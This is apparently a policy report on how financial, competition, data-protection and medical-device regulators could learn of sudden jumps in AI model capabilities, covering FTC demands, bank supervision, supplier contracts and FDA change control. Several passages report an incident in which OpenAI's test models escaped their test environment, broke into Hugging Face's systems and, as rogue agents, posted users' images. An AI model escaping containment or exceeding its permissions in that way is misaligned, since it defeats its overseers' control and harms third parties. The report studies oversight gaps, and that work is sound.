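A regulator may have the right to demand information from a developer abroad and still not receive it. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek 20 days to explain how it used personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Within days the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, but it never got the explanation. China's Data Security Law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. American developers with London offices are easier to reach, but their test results may belong to the parent company. In 2021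 the UK Supreme Court held that the Serious Fraud Office could not use a general power to make KBR, an American company with no fixed place of business in Britain, hand over documents held abroad. The judgment concerned a different statute, so its effect on section 165A is unclear.

The restrictions on sharing matter almost as much, because without them a bank supervisor could use the answers the FTC receives. The FTC shares confidential files for law enforcement, so a foreign bank supervisor that wanted to prepare banks for attacks rather than prosecute anyone would probably not qualify. British law is more helpful. The PRA's *Information use* (2014) explains that the PRA may use section 165A to collect information to pass to another body.

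### The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC's 2026 investigation is the clearest example of an existing regulator using its compulsory powers on developers after their models became more capable. An FTC spokesperson said the agency opened it in the summer, while a senior official said "a few weeks ago" (Constantin, 2026, *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*). The official also said it began before the incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The incident involved more than 1,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves).

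The FTC confirmed the investigation on 30 September. By then developers had disclosed a series of break-ins, and Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of potential incidents. On 28 September, OpenAI had also said it would halt the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done badly in safety tests. A regulator could use a legal demand to obtain test results like these, though in this case the public learned of them from OpenAI.

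On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. In demands of more than 50 pages each, it asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News but declined to comment further (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

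The selection makes sense for a consumer protection case, because marketing could be deceptive if a company advertised a model as safe while its own records showed otherwise. The privacy policies may matter because rogue agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on other websites at least 53 times (Deutscher, 2026, *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*). Records of incidents and safeguards may well include evidence of new abilities, but the public accounts don't indicate that the FTC asked for dated test results, which would show a jump most directly.

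OpenAI's spokesperson replied, "We will engage constructively with the FTC." Anthropic had not issued a statement when *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* was published (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic later said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). That article appeared on 26 October, the day the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and the company began pitching its shares to investors. People at other AI companies had also received such demands, but the FTC did not name them.

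As of early December the FTC had announced no findings, which is not surprising after less than two months. In an earlier case, the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for information that covered, among other things, how the company assessed risks before releasing a model. *The Washington Post* published the demand in July 2023, and a year later the FTC had published no findings from it.

The FTC's demands came too late to give early warning of a capability jump. It sent them 190 days after Anthropic announced Mythos and 85 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. If the senior official was right, the FTC was already investigating AI companies before that disclosure, yet the public first learned the cause of the break-in from OpenAI. The developers' responses may still show what they knew and when, which would help the FTC decide whether they misled customers, but a bank would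 have needed the warning in the spring.

The FTC also plans to request information from METR, a nonprofit testing organisation, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) and other news reports. METR helped OpenAI investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic hired it to review incidents involving its own agents. An outside tester's files would let the FTC check a developer's answers against an independent record. But developers may give testers less access if they expect the results to reach an enforcement agency.

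Politics could also affect what developers volunteer, because a developer that believes regulators will use what it discloses against it may disclose less in future. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which oversees the administration's response to AI incidents. Ferguson has accused AI firms of trying to frighten Americans into supporting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Anthropic has warned investors that it expects disproportionate scrutiny from the government.

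### Questions that would expose a jump

A regulator could learn a good deal from four questions, much shorter than the FTC's 50 pages:

1. Which versions of each model have you run since your last answer, including versions used only inside the company, and on what dates did you change the version behind each product name?
2. What did each version score on your tests of dangerous abilities, on what date, and with what tools and token budget?
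3. What can your models now do that they could not do at your last answer, and when did your staff first notice it?
4. Which customers, partners and authorities did you tell about this, when, and what did you tell them?

Asking developers about versions would reveal unannounced updates, and would have distinguished the two versions of Mythos that AISI tested. The FTC could ask any large American developer under section 6(b). The PRA could use section 165A to ask a developer that supplies an authorised firm. A data protection authority could ask which versions process personal data. The FDA could ask a device maker which version its product uses, but would have to rely on the maker to find out.

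Regulators need the date and budget of each test because better elicitation can raise a score without any change to the model, as it did for GPT-5.3 Codex. The FTC has the clearest right to the full set of results. The PRA could justify requesting results on hacking, fraud and perhaps trading. Data protection authorities could request tests of whether a model reveals or infers personal information. The European Commission could obtain test information from a company covered by the Digital Markets Act if it needed it to enforce the Act.

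Questions about new abilities are the most useful and the easiest for a developer to evade, since "new" and "dangerous" are matters of judgement. The FTC and the PRA could define a new ability in advance, for example as one shown when a model first passes a named test. In a market study or a pricing case, a competition authority could ask whether a model can coordinate prices, but it could not ask this as a general safety check.

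Almost every regulator could ask a version of the last question. The FTC would compare the answers with the company's advertising, and the CMA could ask whether early access gave some customers an unfair advantage, which was Nagel's complaint about Mythos. The PRA and FCA could ask banks the same question under section 165. In April, a notice to the British arm of JPMorganChase, which had early access to Mythos, might have been quicker than one to a developer in San Francisco.

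### Suspicion and standing requests

A weakness of these powers is that a regulator has to know enough to ask. Some powers require this by law. The CMA needs reasonable suspicion in a cartel case, and the FTC must describe a possible violation in a civil investigative demand. Section 165, section 165A, section 6(b) and Article 58 have no such requirement. The PRA even has a duty to look for information. Under section 250 of the Banking Act 2009, it "shall collect" information that it thinks is or may be relevant to financial stability (reproduced in Better Regulation, 2013).

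In March 2026 the PRA may have had the legal power to ask Anthropic whether an unreleased model had become much better at hacking, but it had no particular reason to ask that company then. Without such a reason, an official is unlikely to start a dispute with an American developer.

Regulators would not need a specific reason to ask for information if they sent standing requests on fixed dates. Section 6(b) expressly allows the FTC to require "annual or special" reports. In the 1970s the FTC collected annual figures from several hundred large manufacturers about each of their lines of business. The companies sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the programme in 1978. An AI programme would need far fewer recipients. If the FTC sent the same questions to fewer than ten developers a year, it could generally avoid the government-wide clearance required for larger surveys.

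Timing is a bigger problem than legality. If developers report every quarter and have 30 days to answer, the regulator would learn of a mid-quarter jump about two and a half months after it happened, and of a jump at the start of the quarter after four months. If open-weight models take four to seven months to match the new capability, firms would typically have one and a half to four and a half months left to prepare, and in the worst case none. For Mythos, the first-quarter report would have been due on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's public announcement.

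A standing request would work better with a duty to report early when a model passes a named test. Supervisors could then have received a report on Mythos in March, before the announcement. It is less certain that existing powers cover such a duty. A notice under section 165A can require specified information, but a developer could argue that a continuing duty to report future events needs a rule or a new statute. The EU AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models directly and has powers designed for that purpose.

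Compelling developers to answer improves on the conversations that Bailey and other officials already had with them. A company that knowingly gives the PRA false information in response to a formal notice commits a crime, and written answers due on fixed dates are easier to compare than remarks in a meeting. Regulators would still need staff who can tell an important result from a routine one. The FTC was reportedly expanding its technology team for the 2026 investigation before it had received any answers to its demands.

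Even a complete and honest answer covers only what the developer has noticed, and users may discover a new way to elicit an ability months after the last report. Standing requests would also yield little information from Chinese developers that publish their weights and have no office, customer or contract in the regulator's country. For those models, the regulator would have to rely on other people's tests or download the weights and run its own.

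## Supervision through banks and their technology suppliers

Bank supervisors seldom need a formal legal demand to see a bank's records. Their examiners regularly inspect banks and question managers, and they inspect the largest banks all year round. Banks in turn question their suppliers. A supervisor could therefore learn of a capability jump without anyone writing to the developer, as long as the supplier tells the bank and the bank sees why it matters.

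### From supplier to examiner

Supervisors developed this route for statistical models, such as a program that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. Three American agencies revised their advice on such models on 17 April 2026: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* does not prescribe a fixed procedure, but a bank that buys its default-risk model from a software company can easily follow the usual steps.

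The bank begins by entering the model in an inventory of all the models it uses or is developing. A good inventory shows where several models share data, assumptions or a supplier. If the bank records exact versions as well as product names, the inventory also shows when a model has changed.

Next, the bank questions the seller about the model's design, data and performance. Sellers often keep their code and methods secret, and the agencies accept that a bank will learn less from a seller than from its own programmers. The agencies expected more in the 2011 version of the guidance, which called for sellers to give banks test results, keep monitoring their products and disclose what they found. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists streamlined expectations for vendor models among the main changes of 2026.

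The bank then validates the model, checking whether it works as intended and where its limits are. It normally does this before first use, but in an urgent case it may use the model sooner and restrict how staff use it until validation is finished. A model that predicts loan defaults is fairly easy to check because borrowers eventually repay or don't. If the model predicted that 2% of a group would default and 4% did, the bank knows something is wrong.

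Once the model is in use, the bank keeps comparing the model's results with preset thresholds. An examiner can ask for the inventory, the validation report and the monitoring results, and can challenge the bank if they are inconsistent.

This works for the loan-default model because it only predicts defaults. A general-purpose model can do thousands of things that the bank never uses it for, so monitoring a mortgage assistant's answers will not reveal that its model has become better at hacking. The bank could add hacking to its tests, but it has little reason to.

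### What the April guidance leaves out

The guidance does not require American banks to apply these steps to general-purpose models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Generative AI produces text, images or code, and agentic AI carries out tasks by itself. The agencies published this exclusion ten days after US officials warned the largest banks about Claude Mythos.

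The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Examiners can still act if poor management of models leads to an unsafe practice or a breach of the law. Banks are to choose suitable controls themselves for anything the guidance does not cover.

There is a reasonable case for the exclusion, because a letter drafted by a language model, unlike a default prediction, has no later outcome to check it against. Applying the old tests strictly could take a bank months and produce paperwork of little value. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, accepts that the old framework was slowing careful use of language models. But it criticizes the agencies for removing the framework without replacing it, even though examiners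 will still ask banks how they test and monitor generative AI. The agencies did promise to seek comments on banks' use of generative and agentic AI "in the near future".

Until the agencies issue something new, banks can use the agencies' 2023 guidance on suppliers. The advisory firm Tyche Consulting says this guidance still governs models that a bank rents rather than owns. It suggests contract terms that require a supplier to report mergers, new subcontractors and other changes that could affect the service. If the model behind a mortgage assistant became able to hack, the mortgage service would not change, so the supplier could comply fully without reporting the new ability, which a supervisor would want to know about.

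According to *The Diligence Wall*, a newsletter article about Anthropic's AI agents for finance, the exclusion moves such agents from model-risk review to a supplier-risk assessment that the bank must do alone. The first item on the article's checklist is whether someone without technical training could reconstruct which prompt, model version, tools and data produced each output. A bank that can do this would notice an unannounced update if the supplier's logs distinguish between versions, but it would not learn what else the new version can do.

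Examiners still ask about generative AI. CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* (2026) claims that they already ask banks of every size how they govern the systems that the guidance leaves out. CIMCON sells software for managing models, so it benefits when banks worry about such questions. But state regulators have since prepared to ask much the same thing. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners in September. The playbook covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, though most of the very largest answer to the OCC.

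State attorneys general took the matter to Congress the following week. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) notes that the federal banking agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while the attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach. Congress could place duties directly on developers, which an examiner's playbook cannot do.

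The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from the world's largest economies, has also drawn up twelve sound practices for the use of AI by financial firms. The FSB cannot make binding rules, so the practices change what a bank must tell its supervisor only if that supervisor adopts them.

### How the OCC grades risk

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI, which US federal agencies now call Super Intelligence. It covers the generative and agentic systems that the OCC had left out in April, when banks use them in lending, payments, fraud detection, customer service and other ordinary business. Examiners may use the framework to decide what to look at, but it creates no new expectations for banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners'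 Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), banks do not have to use it to assess themselves.

The OCC suggests that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow. A bank may rate its AI systems by those consequences, by how much authority to act it has given them, and by how closely people supervise them. The rating does not depend on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

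Assigning risk tiers by a system's task, permissions and human supervision is a sensible way to limit mistakes. A drafting assistant with no access to payments cannot send money to the wrong account, however capable it is. Examiners also don't have to judge which model is most capable. But a bank could replace a model with a far more capable one and leave the system in the same tier, because those three factors have not changed.

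The grading also assumes that a model stays within its permissions, which OpenAI's models did not do in the Hugging Face break-in. A drafting assistant that runs inside a bank's network, with access to a few internal tools, might present a similar problem after an upgrade. A failure could then have worse consequences even though the bank had given the assistant no new permissions. To reflect this in the risk tier, an examiner would have to ask how well the bank's restrictions would withstand the new model, and the bank would need to know something about the model's hacking ability to answer.

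The framework does give examiners several openings to ask about changes. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises it component by component:

- A bank may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change. It may also revisit privacy questions when the model or its provider changes.
- The frequency of validation may depend on how fast the system changes and on whether the bank relies on a supplier's continuously updated model.
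- Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance.
- Testing may be more or less rigorous and independent, depending on how much the use matters to the bank.
- Reports to managers may include significant changes, incidents and heavy dependence on one supplier.

All of these are optional, and the bank decides what counts as material. If it considers only whether the assistant still does its job, it will usually decide that a new version is not material. A bank that treated every new version as material would have to reassess its systems many times a year, and it might soon do so carelessly. A better rule would be to reassess when a new version crosses a set threshold on a published test of dangerous abilities, even if the bank's own product works as before.

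Vendor risk is part of the framework's assurance pillar, along with testing, documentation and internal audit. A supplier's test results would fit naturally there, as evidence that the bank's controls keep working. But a supervisor looking for a capability jump would want the same results in order to learn what an attacker could do to every bank.

The OCC could learn more from these records by comparing them across banks, because no single bank could see a pattern that spans several. If twenty banks that use the same developer's model all recorded an unexplained change in its answers in one week, the likely cause would be a silent update, and the OCC could ask the developer or the cloud firm about it. The banks would need to record versions and dates in a similar way, but a framework without requirements does not oblige them to.

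### What supervisors ask and when they can criticise

By October 2026, American supervisors were questioning banks more closely. Anand, Seers and Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that the Federal Reserve and two other top US regulators wanted to know whether banks used Chinese technology, whether they used AI agents for cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

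The banks' answers would help a supervisor after someone else had discovered a jump. If researchers found a dangerous flaw in a Chinese open-weight model, the Federal Reserve would know which banks to call. The question about control comes closest to addressing capability, because to answer it properly a bank must consider what its agents could do if they ignored instructions. But none of the reported questions covers capabilities a model has recently gained, and a bank could seldom answer one that did.

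Open-weight models are a partial exception. A bank that runs one on its own machines has the exact weights and could give an examiner a copy to test, which it can't do with a closed model.

The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were instead pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, according to Anand and colleagues, because they were concerned that advances in AI could disrupt markets sooner than they had feared. A senior executive at a large European bank was worried about major damage within six months. Recovery plans, like faster repairs, are useful even if no one has identified the model.

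A supervisor also needs a way to make a reluctant bank act. American examiners usually issue formal criticism, which the bank must address and which can lead to enforcement. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to reserve such criticism mainly for practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has asked regulators to scrap recent policies of this kind. As Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports, she argues that a higher bar for criticism could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks.

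Supporters of the limits reply that examiners had spent too much effort on policies, procedures and paperwork, and too little on the risks that cause banks to fail. Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had, did not prevent its failure in 2023. Warren's side can use the same case to argue that examiners should have escalated sooner. In a speech covered in *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, also called for lighter supervision where a bank's use of AI carries little risk.

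Warren has the stronger argument on capability jumps. Suppose an examiner finds that a bank can't say which version of a model it uses. This is a gap in documentation that hasn't harmed the bank so far, so it is the kind of finding that the limits discourage. It would become a serious problem if one version turned out to be dangerous. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, is right that examiners already have some tools for the job, but those tools will be less effective if examiners can only advise.

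### Pinned versions and notice of changes

A bank can protect itself from silent updates by requiring version pinning in its contracts. The bank's software then requests one exact version of a model, and the supplier keeps serving that version until retiring it. Without pinning, the software requests a product by name and receives whichever version the supplier currently provides under that name.

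Suppliers offer pinning in several forms. In 2025 Microsoft's cloud service let customers of OpenAI's models move to each new default version automatically, move only when their current version expired, or never move, in which case the application stopped working when that version expired. Amazon's Bedrock service generally kept a model available for at least 12 months and gave six months' notice before removing it. Anthropic promised customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model.

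A pinned version gives the bank time to run the old and new models side by side, and lets an examiner establish which model produced a particular output. But a pin normally fixes only the model. The supplier may still change the safety filters, hidden instructions or tools around it, and any of these changes can alter what users can get the model to do. The newest version is also usually the most capable, so a bank that pins an old one may learn later than others what the new one can do.

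Suppliers' notices usually cover retirement dates, prices and compatibility. To detect a capability jump, a bank would need a clause that requires the supplier to report every change to the model or its safeguards, the results of named tests of dangerous abilities, and the date and budget of each test. The contract should also let the bank pass these results to its supervisor, because a confidentiality clause could otherwise prevent the bank from sharing them without a formal demand.

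A large bank might win such terms, but a small one will generally have to accept the standard contract. The OCC (2025) has asked small banks about their difficulties with their main technology suppliers. Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025) says American regulators have traditionally made banks responsible for overseeing their suppliers, but that the request may signal interest in regulating suppliers more directly.

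### Direct oversight of suppliers

The European Union and Britain have already gone further, and oversee some suppliers directly as critical third parties.

The EU supervises critical technology suppliers to financial firms under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. In November 2025 the three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and markets published their first list of 19 critical suppliers. It includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, software and computing companies such as SAP, Oracle and IBM, telecoms operators such as Orange, and the data company Bloomberg. The authorities have to update the list every year.

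Britain's first designations took effect on 13 July 2026. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* names four companies: Amazon Web Services EMEA, Google Cloud EMEA, Microsoft Ireland Operations and Oracle Corporation UK. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA oversee them jointly.

| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The three European supervisory authorities | The Treasury, generally on the regulators' recommendation |
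| Main criteria | Effect of a large failure; importance of the customers; reliance for critical functions; difficulty of switching | Whether disruption could threaten financial stability or confidence |
| Supplier's duties | Manage technology risk; answer requests; admit inspectors; respond to recommendations within 60 days | Manage risks to critical services; assess and test resilience; report serious incidents |
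| What banks provide | A register of technology contracts, including some subcontractors | Notice of important changes to major outsourcing |
| What suppliers tell banks | Contract terms for critical functions must include notice of developments that could impair the service | Timely information, particularly during major incidents |
| Ways to enforce | Daily penalties for withholding information; as a last resort, national authorities can make firms suspend use | Directions, public censure and limits on serving financial firms |

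OpenAI, Anthropic, the French developer Mistral, Moonshot and Z.ai are on neither list. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop models, but the authorities designated their cloud companies. The FCA says oversight in Britain concentrates on the services that matter to the whole financial system and does not extend to a supplier's entire business. A regulator could ask Google Cloud how it keeps payment systems running, but would find it harder to justify asking about an unreleased Gemini model at Google DeepMind.

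Authorities could designate a developer later. The British Treasury can designate a supplier without a recommendation from the regulators, and the EU lets suppliers volunteer for designation. Once the EU has designated a non-EU company, financial firms may keep using it only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months, which would give supervisors a contact within the EU. But the criteria in both regimes measure how much banks depend on a supplier, so a developer with no bank customers would never qualify, even if its model were the best in the world at attacking banks. OpenAI might qualify one day because thousands of firms would struggle without it.

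In the United States, an older law, the Bank Service Company Act, lets federal agencies examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank, as though the bank performed them itself. The bank has to notify its regulator within 30 days of a new service contract. American banks would like the agencies to use this power more. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) lists the Act among its longer-term ideas, as a tool for holding vendors accountable. It also lists problems with sharing confidential supervisory information. The rules on sharing that information could delay a warning to banks if an examiner discovered something important at a cloud firm.

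### Can rules about continuity catch a new ability?

Supplier oversight exists to keep services running. If export controls took a bank's model offline, as they did with Mythos in June, a designated cloud firm that supplied it for a critical service would have to manage the disruption and keep the regulators and the bank informed. But in April, Mythos caused alarm while it was running normally.

The wording of the rules reflects the same concern with resilience. Under DORA, contracts for critical functions must require suppliers to report developments that might materially affect their ability to provide the agreed service. A model that gains a dangerous ability still provides that service as well as before, so its supplier may have nothing to report. British rules require designated suppliers to assess, test and record changes to their systemic services, which should catch an upgrade that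 might cause an outage. But a supplier could complete that process for a much more dangerous model and find no threat to resilience.

Continuity rules might still alert regulators to a capability jump, because cloud firms have to protect themselves against attackers and so need to know what attackers can do. A regulator could ask each designated firm which new AI abilities have made it change its defences in the past three months. In the EU, DORA lets overseers request any information they need for their task. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft were launch partners in Project Glasswing, many of whose members had Mythos before the announcement. The cloud companies of all three were already on the EU's list of designated firms, so three companies under European financial oversight probably knew about the jump before their overseers did.

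Anthropic may have imposed confidentiality on its partners, and an overseer would have had to think to ask the question. But the question concerns the supplier's own security, which the rules are clearly meant to cover, and the supplier would answer under threat of penalties. Asking it every quarter would take little effort.

The other opening is a general duty in the British rules, which requires a designated supplier to be open and cooperative with the regulators and to disclose anything about itself that they would reasonably expect to be told. Banks have long had a similar duty. The regulators could announce that they expect to be told when a designated supplier starts hosting a model that has passed a named hacking test. A supplier might object that this has nothing to do with resilience, since the FCA describes oversight as limited to the resilience of services to UK financial firms.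 The regulators could answer that a model able to attack the supplier's own customers, or to break out of the systems that host it, is a risk to resilience. That is a good argument, but only for models that the supplier hosts.

### An upgrade behind a bank's assistant

Imagine a British bank whose mortgage assistant uses version A of an American developer's model, which the bank accesses through Amazon Web Services. The developer finishes version B, which answers mortgage questions slightly better than A and can complete a long network attack that A could not. The developer has published a summary of its tests and plans to retire version A in six months.

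| From | To | Duty to tell | Likely message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Cloud firm | Only what their contract requires | Version B is ready; test summary attached |
| Cloud firm | Bank | Contract terms; resilience information under the UK regime | Version B is available; version A retires in six months |
| Cloud firm | UK regulators | Serious incidents and matters they would reasonably expect to hear about | Probably nothing |
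| Bank | UK regulators | Important changes to major outsourcing and matters they would reasonably expect to hear about | Probably nothing, or a routine note |
| Developer | UK regulators | None, unless the PRA sends a formal demand | Nothing |

The cloud firm and the bank could each comply with their duties and hide nothing, yet still leave the regulators uninformed. The cloud firm sees B as one more product in a catalogue that changes every few weeks, and the bank sees it as a small improvement to an assistant that cannot move money.

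The bank's internal checks would add a little. The PRA's principles on model risk have applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital, and they did not exclude generative AI when the PRA issued them. A large bank might therefore list the assistant as a model and test version B before switching. It would compare answers on mortgages, check that the assistant still refused to give unauthorised advice, and record a pass. An examiner reading the file a few months later would learn only that the model had changed and had passed the bank's tests.

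In the EU, the bank would also have to record, test and approve the change under DORA. Its register of contracts would name Amazon but might not name the developer, because the register covers subcontractors mainly for critical or important functions, and a mortgage assistant may not count as one. A cloud firm that runs a licensed copy of a model on its own machines could also argue that the developer is not its subcontractor. In the United States, a version change under an existing contract would probably not require new notice under the Bank Service Company Act.

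American banks must also tell their regulator about a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred. *The Interagency 36-Hour Computer-Security Incident Notification Rule Applied to Bank AI Systems* (Venkataraman, 2026) applies that deadline to failures of AI agents, outages at a model's supplier and theft of data through manipulated prompts. Version B has caused no such incident, and the 36 hours would begin only after it, or someone using it, had caused harm.

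If the switch from A to B is instead a silent update, and the bank has not pinned its version, the bank receives no message. Its monitoring might pick up a change in tone or answer length, and a careful analyst might ask the cloud firm about it. The cloud firm would know which version it was serving if it hosted the model itself, but if it only passed requests on to the developer, it might have to ask the developer.

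Better contract terms would help more in this case than any of the supervisory regimes. If the developer had to send the results of its dangerous-ability tests with each new version, and the cloud firm had to pass them on, the bank would have the evidence on the day of release. The PRA could then ask a handful of large banks to forward these notices, since it needs only one copy to be alerted. The bank would not have to understand the hacking results, because the PRA could take them to AISI. But the notice would arrive only when the developer offered the model to customers, and most banks would receive no notice of a restricted model like Mythos.

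## Change control for medical devices built on another company's model

A medical device maker usually has to show a regulator what its product does before selling it, and must then check whether each later change affects safety. A bank can switch its assistant to a new model without a regulator's approval, so an update to the model inside a medical device should leave more evidence than the mortgage assistant's upgrade did. But the rules assume that the device maker controls the changes, and when another company supplies the model, that company often controls them.

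### Which software the FDA regulates

In the United States, AI software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). Scheduling and billing tools are usually not medical devices, even if they use the same general-purpose model as one.

Congress also excluded some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a health professional decide what to do for a patient. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

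- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional, and not a patient.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software.

The last condition is hard to apply to language models because they can write a plausible explanation for almost any answer, whether or not it reflects how they reached that answer. The FDA updated its guidance on the exclusion in January 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency's later ideas on generative AI draw on that guidance but do not change it.

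Most of this depends on what the maker intends, which is easier to establish for a scanner than for a model that answers any question. DiAngelo (2024), in *What does the advent of generative AI mean*, thought generative AI might strain the FDA's frameworks to the point of failure. A product can also depart from its intended purpose without an update. In its summary of the FDA's concerns, the Norwegian Directorate of Health gives the example of a tool that summarises a consultation and adds a false diagnosis nobody discussed.

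It is unclear how many authorised devices contain a language model. The official position, which a government spokesperson confirmed to MedTech Dive, is that none uses generative AI. However, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) says that a product from UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, has a language-model function. Both may be right, because the product apparently uses conversation to deliver a fixed medical protocol. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* adds that makers describe new architectures in older "deep learning" terms to get through review more easily. Innolitics prepares FDA submissions for clients, so it has seen such filings but also has a commercial interest in them. If it is right, the FDA could not produce a full list of the devices affected by a change to a particular model.

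### From approval to change control plan

The maker of a program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays will probably file a 510(k) submission, arguing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval.

After a device receives 510(k) clearance, its maker decides whether each change requires a new submission. It does if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. Otherwise the maker documents its reasoning and proceeds. The FDA may see that record only at an inspection, so the agency can remain unaware of even a well-documented change for years.

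A change control plan lets a maker agree certain changes with the FDA in advance. The plan describes the changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The X-ray program's maker might plan to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner, and promise to release the new version only if it finds at least as many collapsed lungs as before. If it does, the maker can release it without another submission to the FDA. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA accepted the first plans in 2020, several years before Congress expressly authorised them.

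The law Congress passed in 2022 also lets the FDA require a change control plan to include notification if the device does not function as intended under the plan. The FDA could use this to require a report whenever an updated device fails an agreed test. Those reports would help detect capability jumps only if the tests covered abilities the device isn't supposed to have.

Monitoring continues after release, and under the FDA's quality rules, a change to the design triggers new checks. But Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that a generative device's performance can drift over time without any distinct change to trigger those checks.

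### When the developer changes the model

A device maker that rents a model, unlike one that trains its own, may not know when the model changes. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which helps a little. Where applicable, the maker must have a written agreement that its supplier will notify it before changing a purchased product in a way that affects whether the product meets the maker's requirements.

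Device makers have a firmer basis than banks for demanding notice of changes to a supplier's model. But their agreement with the supplier requires notice only of changes that affect the device maker's own specifications. If those specifications cover only accuracy on chest X-rays, the supplier need not mention a new ability that leaves that accuracy unchanged.

A developer may also retire a model before the FDA clears a device that uses its replacement. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, while the FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's answers. A maker that needs a new clearance and starts work when the notice arrives would have to withdraw the device or run it on a version the FDA hasn't cleared once the old model is retired. An open-weight model avoids this problem because the maker can keep running its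 own copy.

In principle, a change control plan could cover every future version of a developer's model that passes a fixed set of tests. But according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), these plans work for changes that a device maker can specify beforehand, and updates to general-purpose models are hard to specify. The device maker often doesn't know what the developer will change, or why.

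Device makers can run some checks without the developer's cooperation. In October 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether a maker could repeat a standalone performance test every night to detect unexpected changes to a cloud supplier's model. A nightly test could reveal an unannounced update within a day if the update changed the answers to the test questions. Random variation will also cause some false alarms. A maker could combine the test with pinning the model to a fixed version and setting an alert for changes to the supplier's version label.

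### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for views on these problems in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page paper with 26 questions. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether the FDA's existing legal powers cover its ideas or whether the agency would need new ones. Lenz thinks the ideas about testing before approval fit existing processes. Monitoring after approval is the part that would catch an update, but Lenz thinks the ideas about it may need new authority.

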